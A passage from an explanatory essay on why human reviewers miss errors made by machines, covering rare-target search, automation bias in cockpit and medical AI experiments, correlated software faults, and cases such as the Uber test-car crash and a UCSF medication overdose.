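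Reviewers may not be able to make that adjustment at will. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this aspect of search, and that it does not help much to remind oneself how important a rare target is. Errors may also have different consequences for the reviewer than for the organisation. An employee who hears a complaint after every false alarm but seldom learns about a miss has a reason to keep the criterion high, even if the organisation would prefer a lower one.

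### Whether a more reliable machine lets fewer errors through

When a machine makes fewer errors, the reviewer misses a larger share of them. The table shows the results for 100,000 items if the reviewer has d′ = 3 and always uses the criterion that is best when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Items with an error | Errors made | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
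| 10% | 10,000 | 22% | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 51% | 487 | 513 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 79% | 21 | 79 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 94% | 0.6 | 9.4 |

The total number of escaped errors still falls. Cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent reduces the errors made by a factor of ten and the errors that escape by about six and a half. The fall does not depend much on the model, because a miss rate of 51 per cent can at most double, so any improvement that more than halves the number of errors must reduce the number that escape. At the miss rates measured in 2005, participants shown 10,000 displays would also miss fewer targets as prevalence fell, with 350 missed at 50 per cent prevalence, 160 at 10 per cent and 30 at 1 per cent.

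As in the earlier arithmetic, an organisation can lose this benefit by producing more, but here this happens even if it hires enough reviewers to spend as much time on each item as before. If output rises from 100,000 items to a million while the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the number of missed errors rises from 513 to 789.

The reviewer also contributes less as the machine improves. At 30 seconds an item, checking 100,000 items takes 833 hours. The organisation pays for about 1.7 hours of review per error caught when the error rate is 1 per cent, and about 40 hours when it is 0.1 per cent. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to recognise. If d′ fell from 3 to 2 as a result, the reviewer would miss 99 of the remaining 100 errors. The output would be better than before, but almost entirely because of the machine, and the reviewer would not be a reliable safeguard.

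### Looking without seeing

Drivers who hit a motorcyclist or pedestrian often insist that they looked in the right direction and saw nobody. Road safety researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. In their 2022 review, Wolfe and colleagues apply the term to many other oversights, including typos missed in proofreading, and propose a shared explanation for them.

During a search, the eyes rest on each spot for about a quarter of a second. In a display of scattered letters, about 17 might be close enough to that spot to identify, but a person can process at most 8 to 12 of them before the eyes move on. People also abandon an item if they don't identify it quickly, and abandon the whole search if they find nothing for long enough. When targets are rare, people require more evidence before accepting an item as a target, and they give up the search sooner. Throughout the search,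 their general impression of the scene convinces them that they have seen everything in it.

People can look straight at an error and not notice it. In one experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan. Radiologists searching for small white nodules missed it, even though eye tracking showed that they almost always looked at or near it. In another experiment, people searched for particular objects, such as one specific shoe, and for broad categories, such as any fruit. When the particular objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate they missed the particular objects.

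An editor who checks an article for "anything wrong" is looking for a very broad category of error. If most of the errors are spelling mistakes, the editor may become quick at finding those and miss something stranger, such as a food bank in a list of tourist sights, even after reading every line. A signature or a record of time spent on the page does not show that the editor noticed what was there.

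### The Uber test car

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the car to take over if the system failed, but she was looking away from the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board named "automation complacency" as one factor in the crash. In its report, the board described the research on people who monitor automation for failures as consistent and wrote that "humans are very poor at this task". Green cites both findings in *Death By Uber 3*, an analysis that disputes how the Tempe police assessed Vasquez's conduct.

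Vasquez had already travelled the same route 72 times. Green describes those runs as uneventful and says the NTSB accepted that they explained her inattention. They gave her repeated experience of watching the road and having nothing to do, but they were weak evidence that the car was safe. A car that failed dangerously once in every 100 runs would still have almost an even chance of completing 72 without a failure.

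Green cites simulator studies of this effect. In one, people driving an ordinary car took about 0.9 seconds to respond when another vehicle was about to enter their lane, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Another study tested people supervising a simulated car that usually braked for pedestrians who crossed its path. As long as the system sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian, the supervisors stayed alert and braked in time. After a series of trials in which it detected every pedestrian, most of the cars hit the next pedestrian the system missed.

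The crash is an imperfect example of the prevalence effect, because Vasquez wasn't looking at the road and so could not have applied any criterion to what was on it. She said she was doing a task for her job, while others suspected she was watching television. Either explanation fits the pattern that *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes, in which drivers who supervise automation lose vigilance and turn to other activities. Green argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, but accepts that Vasquez would have had a better chance of avoiding her if she had been looking.

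### Whether people are incapable of watching for rare events

In his essay on Pluralistic, Doctorow claims that humans are "neurologically incapable of maintaining vigilance in watching for rare occurrences". He points to American airport screeners, who find water bottles all day but miss weapons that testers smuggle past them. The worst figures support his claim. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

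People can detect many rare targets, so "incapable" is too strong. The radiologists in the hospital found 70 per cent of the test cancers when only about 1 per cent of cases had one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at a European airport detected 88 per cent of the fake weapons that software had projected into their X-ray images. Seeing fake weapons regularly may lead screeners to expect threats more often, so they may detect a smaller share of real ones.

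Doctorow's explanation is also doubtful. He argues that the brain reassigns the neurons behind a skill when a person stops practising it. Skills may well fade over years, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, but the prevalence effect appears within a single experiment and leaves people's sensitivity largely unchanged. The radiologists had not lost the ability to recognise the cancers they missed in the clinic.

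He is closer to the truth when he calls the problem inescapable, since most attempts to reduce it have failed. In one series of experiments, researchers had people search in pairs, forced them to slow down and tried several other changes. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports some success from scattering known targets with feedback through the task, but the benefit was largely limited to the kinds of target inserted. People can watch for rare events, but without changes to the task they will usually miss a larger share of them than if the same events were common.

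Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images. Judging whether a paragraph or a piece of code is correct also takes reasoning, which rarity may affect differently. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people received no feedback and reacted to rarity in the opposite way, by including items in the rare category they had previously left out. A reviewer of nearly flawless text might likewise start flagging trivial faults, which would add false alarms without necessarily catching more of the serious errors.

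## Why people accept wrong answers from machines they trust

In most of the search experiments described above, people saw only a picture. A person who reviews machine output usually also sees the machine's answer, such as a recommended diagnosis or an article that software has marked as ready to publish. If that answer is wrong, the reviewer may miss an error they would have caught on their own.

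### How a suggested answer changes the check

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a recorded heartbeat is normal. Without software, the doctor listens and considers what the sound could be. If software has already labelled the recording "normal", the doctor may only check for anything that clearly contradicts the label. The label acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little. A faint murmur that would have made the doctor replay the recording may now seem like background noise, so the doctor stops listening sooner.

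A doctor who hears the murmur must still decide whether to overrule the software. Disagreeing takes time and a reason, while agreeing may take one click, and a doctor who disagrees will look careless if the software is right. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports research in which employers often penalised workers who overrode an AI system, even when the worker's decision was better. Workers who expect to be penalised have a reason to approve advice they doubt.

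Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran several of the early experiments, suggested further causes in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). People prefer the option that takes the least mental effort. They also tend to work less hard in a group, and may treat a computer as a teammate who shares the responsibility. They may also defer to a computer as an authority because they think it is smarter than they are. The magazine added that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine.

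Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because these causes call for different responses. The term implies that people trust the machine too much, so managers respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, training about trust won't help an employee who fears a reprimand for disagreeing.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five of her studies, distinguishes two ways people make commission errors. They may act on the machine's advice before looking at any other evidence, or they may look at the other evidence and give it too little weight. Telling reviewers to look at the evidence first should help with hasty action, but it may not help those who have seen the evidence and still believe the machine.

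### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. They gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right.

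The students flew eight flights of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in total. The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

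But the aid still improved performance overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses in Skitka's report. In the third row, the number for students without the aid is the total minus the first two rows. The differences were calculated before rounding.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
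| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

Each correct instruction from the aid added about 0.13 correct responses per student, and each failure removed about 0.5. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate is rough, because students might have watched the gauges more closely if the aid had failed that often. Still, it shows how an organisation's results can improve after it installs a machine, even as its employees become worse at catching the machine's errors.

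The experiment is good evidence that the bias is real because the students had no sound reason to follow the aid when a gauge contradicted it. They knew the gauge was always right, and all who had the aid recalled this correctly afterwards. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the bias is in workplaces, since the participants were students earning course credit on an unfamiliar task in which nobody could get hurt.

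Pilots made similar mistakes. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of aircraft with computerised displays opportunities to make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today describes trials in which researchers reminded pilots before a simulated flight that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if nothing else indicated one. An organisation therefore can't establish how its reviewers behave by asking them what they would do.

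Adding a second person may not solve the problem. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the gauges and map. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who worked alone. One member of each pair also steered the aircraft while the other solved multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test two people who were only checking. But real co-pilots, and many second reviewers in offices, also have other work to do.

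The same experiment tested warnings. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. A warning about bad advice can make people more suspicious of the instructions they receive, but when the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to be suspicious of.

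### Complacency as a division of attention

Omission errors have a different explanation, which starts with the person's other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

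After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The difference disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This looks different from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when watching is a person's only job. A failed gauge may be easier to see than the faint signals in vigilance experiments, so a person who is free to look at it will usually notice.

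Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on such results in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. If someone flying an aircraft neglects the steering, they get immediate feedback because the aircraft drifts off course. If they neglect the automatic monitor, usually nothing happens, so their attention moves towards the steering. They report that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Inattention can also contribute to commission errors, because a person may look at the gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

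Some of this shift in attention is sensible. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always catches any error, and that each missed error takes 50 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 1 answer in 50 is wrong. A reviewer who skips the check is saving time if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 answers, but is complacent if it is wrong once in 20. A manager can't tell from one missed error which kind of reviewer they have.

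In Skitka's study, students who used an automated aid were less vigilant than the other students, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. The aid correctly announced 94 per cent of events, but they guessed only about 81 per cent, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. These results do not support the idea that complacent people overrate the machine. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Still, the findings suggest that publishing a machine's error rate would not be enough to make people check it properly.

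### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Experiments with AI in medicine have found similar errors among professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in clinical work. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, and gave them a suggested rating for each that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

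| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not include ratings made without suggestions, so the gap in performance between correct and wrong suggestions may come partly from correct ones raising it and partly from wrong ones lowering it. The suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, which is a high rate for a medical product. Radiologists using a more accurate product would see fewer wrong suggestions but might check each suggestion less closely.

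Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) addressed the missing comparison in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and also tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half of the sounds in each block were abnormal.

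The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90 per cent were right in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own classification and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording as often as they liked, and gave a final answer. Researchers call this second procedure "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think about the case before they see the machine's answer. This group's first answers also showed how well they did without help.

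Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so the recordings had not become much harder. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI because they rejected some of its bad advice, but they accepted enough of it to do worse than they would have done without the AI.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who had already given their own answer were right 52 per cent of the time, where random guessing would score 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. It is less certain that judging first did harm. The two groups changed differently over the four blocks, and the difference was statistically significant. But even if the order made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the last block would arise by chance about 9 per cent of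 the time, because each group had only 24 people and individuals varied widely.

In the group that judged first, the AI contradicted every correct first answer in the last block, because it was wrong about every sound. If 80 per cent of those first answers were right, for example, participants must have abandoned about a third of their correct answers to end up 52 per cent correct. They had listened to the recording and reached the right conclusion, so a failure to look at the evidence can't explain these errors. This is Skitka's other route to a commission error, in which people consider the evidence but give it too little weight.

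At the start of the experiment, a doctor could reasonably switch to the AI's answer. A doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and who believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, should expect the AI to be right in about six out of seven disagreements. The experiment is therefore a less pure test of bias than Skitka's, in which students knew that the gauges were infallible. But this doctor should also expect to disagree with the AI in only about two of every ten cases. In the last block, a doctor that accurate would have disagreed in about eight of every ten, which should have raised doubts about the AI.

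Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without a prompt that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The group that judged first also lost confidence in its unaided answers, and did so before it lost trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96 per cent accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

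The trial is small and artificial. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, and the trial cannot separate their effects. In practice, doctors can also examine the patient, but they have less time, and a real fault may be harder to notice than an AI that goes from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

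Wrong advice does not always lower accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items that an automated system passed to people because its confidence was low. The AI was right about 46 of them and wrong about 76. When people saw the AI's answers, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the items it got right and by about 5 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Yet people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Both findings can be true if many of them would have given a different wrong answer without help. Seeing the AI's answers did little harm to their accuracy on those items, but it made them poor at catching the AI's errors, which was the reason for sending them the items.

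### How much the AI label matters

A machine's answer may influence people because it is usually right, because it comes first, or because a machine gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, isolated the effect of the source. They gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. They also randomly made the score too harsh or too lenient. The experts then gave their own revised score.

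Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed an AI had given it. The work and the error were the same in both cases, so only that belief can explain the difference. The finding concerns harsh scores and may not extend to lenient ones. But harsh errors are the ones that hurt students, and teachers who review grades given by software may correct fewer of these errors than they would if a colleague had done the grading.

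Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the teachers said they distrusted AI. Like the pilots who shut down an engine because of one warning, they behaved differently from what their stated opinions would suggest. An organisation that hires sceptics to review an AI system therefore can't be sure that they will overrule it.

### What happens when the machine explains itself

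A common proposal is to have the machine explain its answers. This should help if the explanation contains something the reviewer can test. If software reports "abnormal, with a murmur between the first and second heart sounds," a doctor can listen for that murmur. A report of "abnormal, because the pattern resembles known disease" may sound just as convincing, even though it gives the doctor nothing to check.

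The evidence on whether explanations help people catch AI errors is mixed. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment on early-stage screening decisions that compared AI recommendations with and without a written explanation. The researchers found that explanations could suppress "productive overrides", in which a person spots and corrects an error by the AI, while recommendations without explanations worked well for this task. Okoone, a business site, cautions that this result does not justify unexplained AI in general, since organisations also need explanations for audits and accountability. It advises organisations to measure how explanations affect people's decisions instead of assuming that they help.

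Total accuracy can hide the harm that explanations cause. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, and explanations prevent 20 mistaken refusals of small loans but lead reviewers to approve five large loans they would otherwise have correctly refused. Reviewers make 15 fewer errors, but the bank may lose more money. An average also combines cases where people accept good advice more readily with cases where they accept bad advice more readily. A test of an explanation should therefore report separately how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

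*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that programs such as chatbots may increase automation bias because their fluent, confident prose conveys more certainty than their answers deserve, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

Schlicker and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations and signs of uncertainty, which they recommend as cues that might help doctors notice errors. They cite a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, who propose partial explanations as a way to reduce over-reliance because the reader has to do some of the reasoning before agreeing. However, extra information is useful only if people compare it with the case in front of them. In Schlicker and colleagues' own study, participants could see two kinds of picture of each heart sound, and most did not report any decline in the system even after the pictures stopped matching the sounds.

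### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct advice from machines. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and participants 81 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. The researchers selected 200 ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe stenosis according to expert cardiologists. The AI correctly classified all 100 severe cases. Five other cardiologists reported on the scans with and without the AI's help, which did not improve their rates of diagnosis.

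The cardiologists still made some use of the AI. With it, they agreed with one another more often, reported faster and made better use of referrals for further investigation. They may have taken its advice as a reason to order another test rather than change the diagnosis, which could be sensible for a doctor who doesn't know that the AI is right every time. Five readers are too few to show how cardiologists in general behave. The researchers' affiliations also include Echo IQ, a company in Sydney, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the AI's perfect score.

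Reliance on machines can change over time, and people can follow them too little in one setting and too much in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky who began using a tool that estimates the risk posed by a defendant. The judges at first adjusted their decisions to its recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits, whereas complacency would have led them to rely on it more. Unlike a pilot with an autopilot, a judge has to reach a decision in every case, seldom gets clear evidence that the tool was right, and may have strong views of their own. The same book cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

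A worked example shows why it is so hard to rely on a machine by the right amount. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a diagnostic program that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. Suppose that each diagnosis is a choice between two options, and that the doctor and the program make their errors independently. Out of 100 patients:

- Both are right about 72 and both are wrong about 2, so they agree on 74.
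- The program is right and the doctor wrong about 18.
- The doctor is right and the program wrong about 8.

If the doctor always accepts the program's answer, 90 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 80 if the doctor always insists on their own answer and 85 if they settle each of the 26 disagreements by tossing a coin. To beat the program, the doctor must settle more than 18 of the disagreements correctly. Their own opinion is a poor guide because it is wrong in most of these cases, so they need some other clue, such as knowing which kinds of patient the program tends to misdiagnose.

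For this reason, In-Mind argues that human involvement tends to lower average accuracy in tasks where the AI is better than people. An organisation may still have good reasons to accept a lower average. For example, those 8 patients may be the ones a wrong diagnosis would harm most. The argument also does not apply when the machine breaks down, because its past accuracy no longer predicts whether it is right.

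Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The stricter one requires the person and the machine together to do better than the machine alone, and the more lenient one requires them to do at least as well as the person would without it. Participants in their study failed the stricter standard while the AI worked well and the more lenient one after it had deteriorated. Telling them to trust the AI less would have improved the later results and probably worsened the early ones. They lacked a way to tell whether the AI was still working well.

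### Whether relying on machines erodes skill

Bainbridge's worry about plant operators losing their skills also applies to people who check a machine's answers. A doctor, for example, can correct an AI only if they can recognise the right answer.

Much of the early concern came from aviation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reported on a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Aviation Today had earlier suggested that pilots who switch off the computer to practise flying by hand are also likely to monitor it better when it is on. That is plausible, but pilots who choose to practise may already have been more careful.

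In medicine, much of the concern centres on a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues reported a risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopy. During the procedure, the doctor examines the colon with a camera while the AI points out possible growths on the screen. A doctor used to these prompts might search less thoroughly without them.

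The study covered several centres, so one unusual hospital is less likely to have produced the result. But it was observational, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other factors could explain any change in how doctors perform after AI arrives. Their patients may differ from earlier ones, their workload may have grown, or they may keep the AI for the examinations they consider hardest. Even if the AI did cause a decline, doctors may have kept the skill and changed their habits. A doctor who has learned to wait for a prompt could recover within days of working without one, while a doctor who no longer recognises a growth would need retraining.

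A randomised trial could separate these explanations by assigning some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then testing both groups unaided. Repeating the test after a few weeks without AI would show whether any loss was temporary. In the heart-sound trial, everyone saw the AI's answer and only the timing was randomised, and the trial was a single experiment rather than months of work. Its participants lost confidence in their unaided judgement without becoming less accurate. If the same thing happens at work, doctors may start deferring to a machine before their skills decline, and then lose those skills through disuse.

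Suppose a real loss of skill lowered the doctor's unaided accuracy in the earlier example of 100 patients from 80 to 70 per cent, while the program's stayed at 90. The cases in which the doctor is right and the program wrong would fall only from 8 to 7, but those in which the doctor is wrong and the program right would rise from 18 to 27. When the two disagreed, the doctor would be right about one time in five instead of almost one in three. The doctor could still correct nearly as many of the program's errors as before, but would have to distinguish them from many more cases in which the doctor was mistaken.

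## How missed errors turn into disasters

A program that gives one patient a wrong diagnosis may give it to every similar patient, and a doctor who accepted it the first time will probably accept it again. A missed error in an automated system can therefore do far more harm than a clerk's mistake, and the harm may spread before anyone reacts. The organisation may also have removed other safeguards because it assumed that a reviewer would catch such errors.

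### One fault in every case

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If clerks make the decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, the average number of errors is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically differs from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In roughly 998 months out of 1,000, the office will make between 70 and 130 errors, and it can hire enough people to correct that many.

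Now suppose a program makes all the decisions by the same rule. It never makes isolated mistakes, but each month there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault makes every decision wrong. The average is still 100 errors a month, but the office makes no errors in 99 months out of 100 and 10,000 errors in the other. The standard deviation is about 995.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If n is the number of decisions, p is the chance that each is wrong, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two decisions, then:

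standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The correlation between mistakes, ρ, is 0 for the clerks and 1 for the program. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of the number of mistakes from 10 to about 100. The gap widens if the office grows to a million decisions a month. The clerks' standard deviation then falls from 10 per cent of the average to 1 per cent, because unrelated mistakes even out, while the program's stays at about ten times the average.

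A bad month also does more harm per error. Suppose the office can correct 200 wrong decisions a week. It corrects the clerks' 100 errors in half a week, so the people affected wait a quarter of a week on average, or 25 weeks in total. After a shared fault, the office needs 50 weeks to correct 10,000 decisions, so the average wait is 25 weeks and the total is 250,000 weeks. A shared fault occurs in only 1 month out of 100, so the expected total is 2,500 weeks a month, a hundred times the clerks' total. A manager who looked only at average error rates would rate the clerks and the program as equally good.

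A fault that affects every decision a program makes should be easier to find than one clerk's mistake. A reviewer who overlooks 98 per cent of faulty decisions still has an 87 per cent chance of spotting at least one in the first 100, if all 100 are faulty and the misses are independent. One repair to the program then fixes the whole stream of decisions, whereas 100 separate mistakes by clerks would each have to be found. But the reviewer will miss every case if they work from the same wrong rule as the program, and finding the fault achieves little if nobody acts on it. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The number of shortfalls should have made people suspect the software, but they accepted the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

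### Speed and lost safeguards

The harm from a fault is roughly the rate at which the system does damage, multiplied by the time people take to notice the fault, find its source and stop it. A clerk who misreads a rule may process a few dozen forms before a colleague notices, while a program that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 600,000 in ten minutes.

An organisation can make the damage worse by relying on its reviewer too much. Suppose an automatic limit stops 90 of every 100 errors, so 10 escape. Adding a reviewer who catches half of those reduces the number to 5. If the organisation then drops the limit because it has a reviewer, 50 errors escape, five times as many as before it hired the reviewer. Designers can make the same mistake before a product exists. Boeing based its hazard ratings for the 737 MAX on how it assumed pilots would respond, but pilots in the accidents responded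 differently.

Adding more checkers helps only if they don't all fail together. A check is independent if its failures have different causes from the failures of the work it checks. Five independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in 100,000. If the last four checkers trust the first, the five together still miss one in ten.

### Thirty-nine pills at a San Francisco hospital

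In 2013 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one (UCSF, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, 2015). He had come in for a colonoscopy and already took the drug, Septra, regularly. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, attended the meeting that analysed the error and later interviewed the people involved for a book.

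The error began with a confusion of units. A doctor entered a dose of 160 milligrams after a pharmacist asked for a change to the order, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. The software read the figure as 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The intended dose was one pill, so the order came to one pill for every kilogram the boy weighed. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) puts the total at 38.5 doses.

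The software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist, and both dismissed the warning. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a page from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality. Wachter told Perna (2015) that there were two million alerts a month, in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor*. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), he described a pharmacist who shared a room the size of a camper van with three others while alerts kept appearing for other medications.

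The order then went to a robot, which fetched the pills but could not question the number. In earlier years a pharmacy technician would have poured the pills from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and questioned the pharmacist. Nobody can be sure of that, but counting out dozens of pills by hand would at least have given the technician time to wonder why there were so many.

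A nurse working on an unfamiliar floor was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She scanned the first pill instead, and the scanner confirmed that the order was for 39 pills. The scanner could only compare the pills with the order, so it would have confirmed any dose the doctor and pharmacist had approved, but the nurse took its confirmation as evidence that the dose was right.

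None of these people had to decide within seconds. The pharmacist was under pressure from other work, but this was a routine evening medicine, and the nurse could probably have delayed it while she rang the doctor. She had no easy way to stop and ask. Wachter said the nurse did not want to look stupid and did not feel she had permission to hold up the process.

The boy swallowed all the pills. He became anxious and confused and felt numb all over, then had a major seizure. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

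Wachter explains the accident with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In this case, the layers were not independent. The nurse trusted the order partly because she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it, and the scanner showed her the same mistaken order. The interviewer on Lean Blog, who had read the book, recalled that the pharmacist had relied on the doctor's good reputation. The checks after the original order therefore gave much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have.

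The Hospitalist concludes that staff kept the wrong dose at each step because they all trusted the electronic record. That describes the nurse well, but the doctor and the pharmacist ignored correct alerts from the same system. They had learned to treat its warnings as noise, which is almost the opposite of automation bias.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

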